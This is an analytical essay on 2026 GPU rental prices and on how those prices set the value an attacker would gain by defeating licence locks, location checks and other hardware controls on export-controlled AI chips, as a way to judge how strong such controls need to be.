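Prices alone understate how tight the market was. Customers who had on-demand H100s would not give them up. SemiAnalysis reported that by March 2026 renters could find almost no H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them. Others renewed H100 contracts at prices agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. Those renewals were probably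 exceptional, because a customer who signed at $3.05 in early 2023 and renewed at that price was paying more than the top of the March 2026 range.

Several uses of AI drove the demand. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and often run in parallel, use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in a single quarter, amid heavy demand for its programming agent, Claude Code. Image and video generation also grew quickly, as did the use of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5. Open-weight models matter particularly for rental prices because their users have to find chips to run them on, and older chips are often good enough.

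Memory shortages held back supply. SemiAnalysis expected first-quarter 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory to be about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new data centres because the expected return no longer justified the outlay. AI developers renewed their H100 and H200 contracts, which kept those chips off the market and worsened the chip shortage for everyone else.

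Demand seems to have been the stronger of the two forces. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, an increase of 61 percent. Rental prices rose despite that growth in supply, so demand must have grown even faster. Memory prices can explain why supply did not grow more.

Hyperscalers' posted prices hardly changed during the shortage. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's founder said that in 2025 people had questioned the need for a price index because they expected computing only to get cheaper. Since January, Li said, neoclouds' on-demand prices had risen 15 to 20 percent for the A100, H100 and B200, while hyperscalers' prices for the A100 and H100 had started high and stayed stable. That stability partly explains why SemiAnalysis's H100 composite barely moved.

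The payoff from freeing a chip can change faster than the chip's design, because a new chip takes years to develop. A regulator who judged a control adequate in October 2025 based on one-year H100 contract prices would have seen those prices rise 41 percent over the next six months.

### Newer chips from March to December

Ornn's price for the B200 rose by 114 percent between early March and late April 2026, partly because it started from a strangely low $2.31. In March the midpoint for a one-year H100 contract was $2.35, so on these numbers the B200 cost no more than a chip with less than half its speed. That same month, SemiAnalysis described B200s as practically unobtainable. Tunguz attributes the low prices to a surge in supply of new B200s in November 2025, which nearly eliminated the chip's premium over the H200. Spot prices may have taken months to reflect the shortage, or Ornn's early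 figures may come from a few cheap providers. Tunguz notes that the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive provider more than doubled between September and April.

Tunguz also observes that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in the B200's price. This is only weak evidence of a link, because major releases have been so frequent that almost any jump would fall near one. Tunguz's second claim is that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. SemiAnalysis says nearly the opposite, that in its experience posted prices often adjust only after the contract market has moved. Figures from early 2026 favour SemiAnalysis, but they don't settle the matter because they compare two different chips. H100 contract prices rose by a third between January and March, while Ornn's spot price for the B200 was still $2.31 in early March.

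Tunguz expected the B200 to settle above $5 for the summer, and it rose well beyond that in the autumn. B200 rents increased by 48 percent between late August and late November, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Silicon Data's indexes for late November were $7.21 for the B200 and $3.08 for the H100, each up 57 percent in a year. That implies a B200 price of about $4.59 in November 2025, nearly twice Ornn's figure for the following March. The B200 is very unlikely to have halved in price over a winter when H100 contracts were rising, so the two indexes must be measuring different parts of the market. Silicon Data's 57 percent is the safer figure for the full year because it doesn't start from an unusual low.

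H100 and B200 rental prices rose equally over the year. If new chips simply made old ones obsolete, the H100's price should have fallen relative to the B200's. An H100 installed in 2023 earned more in late 2026 than it had a year earlier, despite being a year older and a generation behind.

Older chips did worse in the posted prices that *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) collects from 75 providers. The median on-demand price for the newest group, which includes the B200 and B300, rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the group with the H100, H200 and A100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest group's median rose partly because several of its more expensive chips were not yet on sale in October 2024 and were added later. The second group also mixes the H100 with much cheaper chips. But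 the fall for the oldest group suggests that the shortage did not keep prices up for all Nvidia chips.

### The softening of November 2026

In late November, The Information described "a sudden overhang of supply" in an article on unsold servers and falling rental rates. A few days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers were seeing AI start-ups quietly looking for renters. If many of these start-ups have prepaid, they have the same reason to undercut the market as those that resold their H100s in 2024.

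The clearest price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips to Anthropic, Google and others. Parekh reports that it cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, about what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX offered for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below a market rate of $6.53. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, and its indexes for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16 and 9 percent since early November.

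SemiAnalysis told clients on 24 November that it saw signs of a broader cooldown. Investors were already nervous, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius both fell 11 percent that day, according to The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* (2026), an article about a possible glut of chips. Contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 turned out to have fallen 10 percent over the month. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis's data, this was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.

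SemiAnalysis nonetheless does not blame weak demand. It argues that for most of 2026, AI developers and hyperscalers took almost all new capacity on five-year contracts, leaving so few shorter deals that their prices were distorted. New supply has now revived the market for shorter contracts. Nvidia and several smaller cloud companies are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. About 300 megawatts more needs new tenants because of a US rule on remote access by foreign customers. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027 and negotiate the price, which was hardly possible in the spring.

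These amounts are small compared with the whole industry. At about 480 GB300s per megawatt, the first two sources total about 430,000 chips, less than 3 percent of JPMorgan's estimate of 2026 shipments. They could still move prices substantially when few chips were available for short-term rental. If the earlier prices were based on only a few deals, part of the 10 percent fall may also be a return to a more realistic price rather than a loss of value.

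According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, answered that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while large clusters with fast connections between the chips were getting more expensive. He added that SpaceX's average rental price was still rising. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in saying this. But 凤凰网 also reports that SpaceX was trying to rent GB300s from others to run its Grok model, provided the chips were already switched on, so that it could keep its own Colossus 2 data centre for training. This suggests that SpaceX did not expect a glut, since it could otherwise have waited for better terms.

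Prices were also mixed in the last week of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. The H100 and H200 both rose. The B300's premium over the B200 shrank from about 27 percent to 14 percent that week, which looks more like a correction at the expensive end of the market than a general decline. These prices are higher than those in the main B200 indexes, so the weekly changes are more useful than the price levels.

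TechCrunch made the optimistic case on 3 December in *The most important indicator in AI hasn't turned red yet* (2026). Ornn says the November dip has happened once, which is accurate but doesn't show whether a longer decline has begun. After a 57 percent rise, rents would have to fall 36 percent to return to their level a year earlier, and none of the reported declines in Ornn's indexes was that large.

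The supply due in 2027 is a better reason than the November figures to expect lower rental prices. JPMorgan expects 23.3 million AI chips to ship that year, 43 percent more than in 2026. But shipments grew faster than that in 2026 and rental prices still rose, so predicting prices also requires a forecast of demand.

If Musk is right about the split, a secret project that wants 10,000 chips linked together for training would avoid paying rents that are still rising, while a smuggler with a few hundred unlocked chips would be selling into the part of the market where prices are falling.

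## Turning an hourly price into the value of a freed chip

The simplest case is a diverted chip that does nothing without a licence. Unlocking it is worth all the rent it could still earn, minus the cost of running it. At late November 2026 prices, that is about $33,000 for an H100 and $88,000 for a B200, if rents hold steady and each chip has three years left. If a chip stays useful under its control, unlocking it is worth only the difference between its value with and without the control.

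### From one hour to three years

The calculation adds up the chip's net earnings month by month:

V = the sum, for months t = 1 to T, of H × u × (p<sub>t</sub> − k) ÷ (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

V is the chip's value today, T is the number of months it has left, and H is the number of hours in an average month, 730. The chip is busy for a share u of those hours. The rental price in month t is p<sub>t</sub>, and the running cost per busy hour is k. The discount rate r makes later money count for less than money now.

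At Silicon Data's late-November index prices of $3.08 an hour for the H100 and $7.21 for the B200, a chip rented out for all 8,760 hours of a year would gross about $27,000 or $63,000, respectively. An attacker who keeps the chip for its own work saves the same amount in rent. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies the same logic to lawful owners. It values each accelerator-hour lost to slow construction at an H100 rental price of $2.40, because an owner whose own work was worth less than that would do better to rent the chip out.

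No chip is busy all the time, and running one costs money. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of how cloud companies bill for a model's hidden reasoning, assumes that a chip is busy 70 percent of the time, with a range of 50 to 90 percent. Its model has an eight-GPU server costing $285,000, plus 18 percent for networking and storage. Data centre space costs $150 a month per kilowatt, and yearly operations cost 3.5 percent of the capital. The total is about $2.40 per busy hour, but most of that is the hardware purchase, which a thief doesn't pay for. The rest is about $0.65. Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour adds at most another $0.20, bringing the thief's cost to roughly $0.85 per busy hour.

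A B200 costs more to run, at about $1.30 per busy hour. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded GPUs, gives a dealer's quote of $600,000 for an eight-chip B200 system, or $75,000 per chip including its share of the server and network. The hourly figure applies the same rates to that price and to a power draw of roughly two kilowatts per chip, which SemiAnalysis's figures for the GB300 imply.

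These rates are assumptions, and other estimates are far lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the yearly rent of a rack at major cloud companies at $6.6 million to $10.1 million and its operating costs at about $0.2 million, or 2 to 3 percent of the rent. The running costs used here are $0.85 for the H100, which is 28 percent of its rent, and $1.30 for the B200, which is 18 percent. High list prices at the big clouds explain some of the difference, and the $0.2 million may leave out the cost of the building. If running costs were 3 percent of the rent, the H100 would be worth 34 percent more than calculated here and the B200 18 percent more.

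The chip's remaining life is harder to estimate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders assume that a GPU's value falls evenly to zero over six years. An H100 installed in late 2023 would have three years left on that schedule. The example also uses three years for the B200, which is cautious for a newer chip.

The closest guide to the discount rate is the cost of borrowing against AI chips. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its debt because its customers have top credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. No bank will lend against a stolen chip, so 15 percent is probably the lowest rate an attacker should use.

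| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for 8,760 hours | $27,000 | $63,200 |
| Rent if busy 70 percent of the time | $18,900 | $44,200 |
| The same after running costs | $13,700 | $36,200 |
| Three such years | $41,000 | $108,700 |
| Three such years, discounted at 15 percent | $33,300 | $88,300 |

The hourly prices in the main B200 indexes differ by 35 percent, but subtracting the same running costs from each widens the gap in V to 43 percent (about $79,500 versus $113,800). Silicon Data's 24-month contract rate of $5.99, held for all three years, would give a V of about $70,000.

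The table also assumes that nobody takes the chip away. Suppose the attacker has a 5 percent chance each month of losing it to the police, or 46 percent over a year. The B200's value then falls from $88,300 to about $41,700. Good enforcement can therefore reduce the payoff as much as a large fall in rents.

### Profit depends on the number of chips

An attacker with N locked chips already in hand makes a profit of

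N × (s × V − c) − F

where s is the share of chips it frees successfully, c is the cost of working on each chip, and F is the one-time cost of developing the attack. The attacker pays c for every chip, including those that don't survive. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even F, which is the most an attacker could spend on development without losing money: N × (s × V − c).

Nobody has published real values for s and c, since no one has built such a control for AI accelerators. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the attacker frees 80 percent of its chips, spends $2,000 on each and faces flat rents.

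| Chips in hand | Break-even F, H100 | Break-even F, B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $246,000 | $686,000 |
| 1,000 | $24.6 million | $68.6 million |
| 10,000 | $246 million | $686 million |

Each B200 contributes about $68,600 towards the cost of the attack. Ten chips would contribute about $686,000, which might pay a few engineers for a year, and 10,000 would contribute about $686 million, enough for a research programme larger than many semiconductor start-ups can afford. The $88,000 value of a freed B200 is therefore not much help in deciding how strong a control has to be without knowing how many chips one attacker could collect.

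Petrie's threat model for embedded off-switches is a secret $1 billion project targeting at least 10,000 chips. On the figures above, such a project would need about 14,600 B200s or 40,600 H100s to recover its costs. With 10,000 B200s it would lose more than $300 million, so a purely commercial attacker would spend less than Petrie plans for. This margin is reasonable for a design meant to last years, especially since the next rise in rents could eliminate it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a similar scale, covering only uses of thousands of chips for several months.

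Once someone has developed an attack, F is a sunk cost. If the method leaks, the next attacker pays only c for each chip, so even ten chips are worth freeing. The control then deters attackers only if c exceeds s × V, about $70,600 for the B200. A design that relies on the method being hard to find protects every chip until the first success but very few afterwards. Small batches stay protected after the method is public if the design forces the attacker to do slow, expensive work on every chip.

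That slow work also limits large attacks. A workshop that frees 100 chips a week would need almost two years to free 10,000, and the last ones would have only about one year of use left. If rents stayed flat, the average chip would lose a little over a third of its value compared with one freed immediately.

### Chips bought in order to be freed

An attacker who has to buy the chips pays for all of them, including the ones it ruins. With a purchase price B per chip, the profit becomes

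N × (s × V − c − B) − F

At $75,000 for a B200, this attacker loses about $6,400 on every chip before paying anything for development, and a larger operation loses more. Even with F at zero, the attacker would have to free at least 87 percent of its chips to break even. A buyer with a valid licence, who ruins no chips, would make about $13,300 on each over the same three years. The attacker loses about $5,400 on each H100 at $30,000, the price used in both *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

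These results assume the attacker pays full price, but a chip that won't run without a licence may be much cheaper on the black market. With F at $50 million and 10,000 B200s to free, an attacker could pay up to about $63,600 for each locked chip. The price of locked chips would therefore be useful evidence for a regulator. If they sold for little more than scrap value, buyers would evidently not expect to free them, while a price in the tens of thousands of dollars would suggest that someone knew how to.

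### Three price paths

The calculations so far assume flat rents, but rents have rarely stayed flat for long. The table gives V for both chips if rents stay flat, if they fall 21 percent a year, as rents on one-year H100 contracts did until October 2025, and if they rise 57 percent over the next year, as they did over the past year, and then stay flat. All three cases assume that the chip becomes useless three years from now, whether or not anyone has freed it.

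| Rental prices | H100, freed now | H100, freed in a year | B200, freed now | B200, freed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 21 percent a year | $21,400 | $10,500 | $60,500 | $30,900 |
| Stay flat | $33,300 | $20,600 | $88,300 | $54,700 |
| Rise 57 percent, then stay flat | $53,600 | $36,900 | $135,900 | $92,700 |

The break-even F for 10,000 B200s is $464 million if rents fall and about $1.07 billion if they rise. Petrie's billion-dollar project would roughly break even in the second case. The 2.3-fold difference between the two estimates is large for a budget but small next to the 1,000-fold difference between ten chips and 10,000.

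Long contracts suggest that many buyers and sellers expect rental prices to fall. Silicon Data's late-2026 rates for committing to a B200 imply that the second year will cost 22 percent less than the first. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, puts a one-year rental of a GB300 at $6.75 an hour and a six-year contract at about $4.00. A price that starts at $6.75 and falls 22 percent a year also averages about $4.00 over six years. This rate of decline is close to the H100's earlier one, but it probably overstates the fall that people expect, because providers accept a lower price on a long contract partly in return for a guaranteed income.

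There is also reason to doubt that customers can keep paying more. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. A company that rents chips to run models therefore paid more per hour and earned less per token. It can compensate by generating more tokens per hour, but not indefinitely. Phillips adds that spending on AI has slowed sharply even though use has surged.

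Some of the people who predict higher rents would profit from them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with large holdings in AI, expects rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI systems take over the work of improving AI, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's December article. At $100 an hour, a chip in constant use would gross $876,000 a year, and hardly any of the protection under discussion would deter a commercial attacker. The rising path in the table rises much less, to $11.32 an hour for the B200. That is within the $10 to $12 range that SpaceX was already charging for small clusters of Blackwell chips after its price cut, according to Parekh.

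### What a delay costs the attacker

A control can still remove much of an attacker's payoff even if the attacker eventually defeats it. If developing the attack takes a year, the chips earn nothing during that year, and each one loses 38 percent of its value if rents are flat. If rents are falling, each chip loses about half of its value, because the attacker misses the months when rents are highest. If rents are rising, the loss is under a third of the chip's value, although it is larger in dollars.

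The owner of an idle chip can't recover the lost hours later, although customers with flexible work can often wait for a cheaper hour, as *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out. For 10,000 B200s and flat rents, a year's delay lowers the break-even F from $686 million to $418 million. The delay alone therefore gives the regulator about $270 million of deterrence, before counting the salaries that the attacker pays in the meantime.

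If rents fall 21 percent a year, a B200 that an attacker can free only in the last of its three years is worth just $11,900 today, and an H100 is worth just $3,800. After allowing for failures and the $2,000 spent on each chip, the H100 would leave about $1,000 toward the cost of developing the attack.

These estimates assume that a chip stops earning after a fixed date, even if it has sat idle. Chips do lose value as better ones come out, whether or not they are running, but they also lose value through wear, most of which a chip in storage avoids. If wear were the only limit, a year's delay would only postpone the earnings, and an H100 with flat rents would lose 13 percent of its value instead of 38. The H100's rent rose in 2026 although newer chips were on sale, which is a reason not to assume that chips become obsolete quickly. A regulator who counts on delay should therefore check how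 long old chips stay in demand.

### How far off the forward curve was

A forward curve seems a natural way to choose between price paths. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) explains that Silicon Data starts with what customers pay to lock in capacity for different periods, then calculates the future on-demand prices those rates imply. The company calls the result the industry's "collective expectation".

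For November 2025, the curve implied a B200 price of $3.91 a year later. The index reached $7.21, or 84 percent more. Since the B200 had been at about $4.59 when the year began, the curve pointed to a fall of 15 percent and the price rose 57 percent. (Silicon Data launched the curve only in April 2026, so the November 2025 version is presumably a reconstruction from that month's prices.)

The relative error grows in the formula because running costs don't rise with the rent. A busy hour leaves $2.61 after running costs at a rent of $3.91, and $5.91, more than twice as much, at $7.21. Someone who had used the curve to set the strength of a control for late 2026, and had assumed flat rents from then on, would have valued a freed B200 at about $39,000 instead of $88,300. For 10,000 chips, the break-even F would have been $292 million instead of the $686 million that November 2026 prices justify.

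The curve may still be useful despite one bad year, because the forecast covered a shortage that almost nobody had expected. A curve for early 2024 might have done well. But there is reason to expect errors in this direction, because a curve that treats the whole discount on long contracts as a forecast makes future rents look too low. According to Сизов, Silicon Data's own head of research expects rents to keep rising faster than the market predicts, because token prices at the leading AI companies have stabilised after falling over the summer.

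For someone designing a control, underestimating future rents is worse than overestimating them. If rents fall after the design is final, the chips have some protection they didn't need. If rents rise, an attack that used to lose money becomes profitable while millions of chips with the same control are already in use, and nobody can strengthen them quickly. It makes sense to design for rising rents and to treat the forward curve as a low estimate.

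### The purchase price as a check

A chip's purchase price offers a separate check on V, since an ordinary buyer also pays for future rents. In a competitive market, the price should about equal the present value of those rents. If a B200 cost $75,000 and its future rents were worth $100,000 today, investors would borrow money, buy B200s and rent them out. Their orders would raise the chip's price, and the extra chips would lower rents, until the gap closed. If future rents were worth only $50,000, investors would stop buying until the price fell or rents recovered.

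*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this equality when it uses cloud rental rates to estimate what AI companies pay for computing, although many own their chips. It also warns that the market isn't competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the share at over 80 percent and concludes that Nvidia largely sets GPU prices.

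A chip's price can still reflect its expected future rents even though Nvidia has power over prices. A dominant seller can charge far more than a chip costs to make, but buyers will pay no more than they expect the chip to earn. The price will fall short of the value of those rents if buyers can't get as many chips as they want at the going price, or can't finance and house them. Buyers who can will then earn more than a normal return.

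The link holds well on the figures used here. The $75,000 price lies between the B200's value with falling rents ($60,500) and with flat ones ($88,300). Those values cover only three years, and the buyer of a new chip can expect to use it for longer. Over the six years that lenders assume, with rents falling 21 percent a year, V is about $73,600, within 2 percent of the price. The close match is partly luck, since a chip busy 90 percent of the time instead of 70 would be worth about $101,000. But the purchase price gives no reason to think V is wrong by a factor of two or three.

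The same figures can be expressed as a payback time, which is how long a chip takes to earn back its cost. According to Сизов, Ornn estimates about nine months for a B200. At Ornn's price of $8.92 an hour, a chip in constant use would gross about $58,600 in that time, so the estimate seems to leave out idle hours and running costs and to assume a chip price below $75,000. At Silicon Data's price of $7.21 an hour, a $75,000 B200 takes 14 months of constant use to earn back its cost, or 25 months after allowing for idle time and running costs. A payback time of "about a year" is therefore usually a gross figure.

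Even a 14-month payback period would be very short for a machine that lasts six years. Two explanations are plausible, and they have different consequences for a regulator. Owners may be collecting a scarcity premium because others can't enter the market fast enough. Or investors may be insisting on getting their money back quickly because today's high rents may not last.

Contract lengths provide some evidence that customers pay a premium for immediate computing and that providers don't expect today's rents to last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that data-centre capacity costs about $50 million per megawatt and brings in $40 million a year. Cape Fear Advisors found that this revenue matches CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months. At that rate, the capacity pays for itself in 15 months. The five-year contracts in the same comparison bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million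 per megawatt a year, so payback takes between 32 months and just over five years. Providers would be unlikely to give up most of the short-term income for a guaranteed one if they expected rents to stay this high.

According to Nishball and colleagues, competitors are slow to enter because lenders won't finance a new neocloud without a long contract or a guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating, and because data-centre space is hard to get. In July 2026 some neoclouds were asking one-year customers to pay the full contract price in advance, which could cover the cost of the hardware. The article's model gives a yearly return of about 41 percent for renting out GB300s on one-year terms, far above the roughly 10 percent at which CoreWeave could then borrow without backing. The difference looks too large to be only a reward for risk.

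The risk is real, though, and an attacker would have no guarantee like the one Nvidia offers neoclouds. Under a programme that the same article describes, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips for six years if no one else will. In the article's example, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour, which would leave the neocloud with no profit or a small loss. Lenders base the size of their loans on that price, not on the $6.75 an hour that one-year customers were paying.

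If scarcity explains most of the high rents, V could fall quickly once more chips and data centres arrive. If risk explains more, rents may well stay high, but an attacker still has to discount them heavily. Resale prices provide little evidence for either explanation, because installed chips are seldom sold. Cape Fear Advisors note that CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale can't sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business under their loan agreements.

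The purchase price can also cap the estimate of what an attacker gains. Someone who can buy a B200 for $75,000 and get licences for it has no reason to value a freed one at $88,300. Using the lower figure for 10,000 chips reduces the break-even F from $686 million to $580 million. This cap applies only if the attacker can buy at that price. During the 2023 shortage, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market*.

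## How an hour on a freed chip differs from a rented hour

The value of $88,300 for a freed B200 depends on two assumptions: that an hour on the freed chip is worth as much as a rented hour, and that the chip would earn nothing with its control working. The first is roughly right for holders who use the chip themselves, but it greatly overstates the value for those who sell the hours. The second fits a stolen chip that needs a licence. Many other controls would leave a chip useful, so freeing it would add much less value.

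### Repairs and updates

Smuggled chips are the closest existing equivalent to freed chips, because they work but their maker won't service them. CNBC's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025) quotes Nvidia as calling a data centre built from them "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia supports only authorised products. But Nvidia has an interest in deterring the smugglers' customers, and the cost of independent repairs suggests a smaller disadvantage.

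Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails within its three-year warranty. Inside China, about a dozen small companies repair them instead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. Another charges about 10 percent of the chip's original price. People in the trade said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, so the holder of a freed chip might pay for one repair over three years. For an H100, that would cost between $1,400 and $3,000, or 4 to 9 percent of the freed chip's $33,300 value.

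A shortage of spare parts could be a bigger problem. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (GamersNexus, 2025) describes Chinese repair shops salvaging components from dead boards, but a new model of governed chip would have few dead boards at first. If a tenth of freed B200s failed each year and nobody could fix them, the average one would be worth $76,200 instead of $88,300.

The holder of a freed chip also has to do without firmware updates, since any update might restore the control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a governed chip could stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists forced updating as a benefit of licensing because it closes newly discovered security holes. A freed chip would keep those holes and might eventually stop working with new software. That is probably tolerable for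 someone who runs the same programs for three years, but less so for someone with paying customers.

Buyers still accept these drawbacks. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in November 2026, five to six times the US price. A chip without support is clearly still valuable, but these buyers had few alternatives, so the price doesn't show how large a discount they would otherwise have wanted for the missing support.

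### Fast links between chips

Someone who rents a large cluster gets its network too, but someone with 10,000 freed chips has to build one, unless the chips arrived in complete racks. Training depends on the network because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and O'Gara and colleagues consider high-bandwidth communication a key requirement for training the most advanced models. *Who Pays for Thinking?* allows 18 percent of the server price for networking and storage. At that rate, building the network costs about $6,400 per H100, nearly a fifth of what the chip is worth when freed.

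Slower links make a chip less valuable for training, but not useless. Petrie and Aarne note that the H800s DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had about half the H100's bandwidth on one important type of link. DeepSeek worked around this partly by having the chips compute while they exchanged data.

The control may also limit how a freed chip can be used. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the links between chips so that a regulator can verify or limit a cluster's size. A freed chip whose tamper response had erased its secret keys could not identify itself to governed chips, so it could join only a cluster of other freed chips. The first few hundred chips an attacker freed would then be of little use for training a large model, however cheap they were.

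Large clusters also break down often. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times, about once every three hours, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. A cloud company replaces faulty machines from its own stock, but a secret project would have to free extra chips to keep as spares.

These are minor obstacles for a holder that already runs data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes smuggled chips that ended up with such a holder. For a telecoms company with its own buildings, cables and engineers, an hour on a freed chip could be worth nearly as much as a rented hour.

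### Selling freed hours

A seller of hours on freed chips could expect to get the index price only in a severe shortage, because customers have better choices in a normal market. The sublets that SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 suggest that customers will take capacity from an unusual source if they have to.

The seller has to find customers without attracting attention, and the grey market in B300 servers suggests this is hard. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) follows a trader who went to Shenzhen and waited outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was said to be staying. Another 40 or 50 people were waiting there, and everyone the trader asked was a middleman. After two months the trader had closed no deals. Owners deal through middlemen because they can't tell real customers from competitors and fear that someone will report them.

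Someone who rents out hours on a freed chip risks being caught for as long as the chip runs, while someone who sells a server takes that risk only once. Customers also take a risk, because they have to put their data and models on a machine whose owner they probably can't sue. The customers with the fewest alternatives are likely to be people whom lawful providers turn away. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that one Shenzhen vendor of B300s also sells to Russians and Iranians.

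Hyperscalers' prices are therefore a poor guide to what freed hours would sell for. In Sarı's catalogue, an H200 cost $13.78 an hour at Microsoft's Azure and $2.09 at Beam on 5 November 2026. The median on-demand price for an H100 that month was $3.92 an hour, but Lium charged $1.79. At Lium's price, a freed H100 would be worth about $14,000, less than half the $33,300 calculated from Silicon Data's index.

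Interruptible prices provide another estimate. Sarı compared interruptible and on-demand prices for the same chip at the same provider and found a typical discount of 46 percent, both for the newest chips and for the group that includes the H100. At 46 percent below the index price, a freed H100 is worth $12,100 and a freed B200 $38,700. Both values fall by more than 46 percent because running costs don't fall with the rental price.

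The two H100 estimates are close, but neither is the price of an hour on a freed chip. Some listings are cheap because the chip is an inferior version, and only 30 percent of the H100 entries in Sarı's catalogue had confirmed availability. The discount for interruptible rentals also doesn't account for the customer's cost of restarting a job. But these sellers are all lawful, and an illicit seller competing for the same customers should expect to get less.

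The seller might do better in a different market. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent in the second half of November while American rents were falling, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. For a seller in China, Chinese prices are the better guide, and they also reflect how few lawful hours are on offer there.

### No provider to watch the user or cut them off

One advantage of a freed chip over any rented chip is that no cloud company can see the work, report it or end it. A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could rely on cloud companies as trusted intermediaries to check what domestic customers do.

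Customers can buy some secrecy lawfully. Nvidia offers confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The first version covered only jobs on a single GPU. Encryption also can't hide the size of a rental or stop the provider from ending it.

Providers can end rentals quickly when a government or a supplier tells them to. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* covers a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed the route by which Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips abroad. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries now need US licences to buy advanced chips if they supply significant computing to Chinese customers. Within a week, Asian data centres were offering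 American buyers the capacity they had intended for Chinese ones. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already pressed its cloud partners with a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers.

A user who owns the chips can still be detected, however. At about two kilowatts each, 10,000 B200s draw 20 megawatts, a load that a power company will notice and can cut off. Secrecy is also worth very little to most users, since a company training an ordinary model has no reason to pay more to hide its use of the chips.

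### One chip under four controls

Unlocked value is a chip's worth when freed minus its worth with the control working. Ansari's standard is that getting around a control should cost all but the most capable attackers more than complying with it. This standard depends on the same difference, because attackers gain little by getting around a control when complying costs little.

This example uses the B200 from the earlier calculations, at the same rent of $7.21 an hour. If its holder uses the freed hours and loses nothing on quality, the freed chip is worth $88,300 whatever the control was. Its value under the control varies a great deal.

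If a governed chip stops working when its licence expires, it is worth nothing to a thief, who can't get a new licence. Tampering therefore unlocks the full $88,300.

In the location check that CNAS describes, servers in known places send the chip a signal, and the time it takes to reply puts an upper limit on its distance from them. Petrie and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the chip won't run unless it can verify that it is near a trusted landmark. An owner whose chip is in the wrong country can ship it back. If shipping costs $3,000 and leaves the chip idle for two months (invented figures), the governed chip is worth $79,400 and freeing it adds only $8,900. If customs officers would seize the chip on its return, the check is as severe as a refused licence. A check that only reports the chip's location leaves every hour usable.

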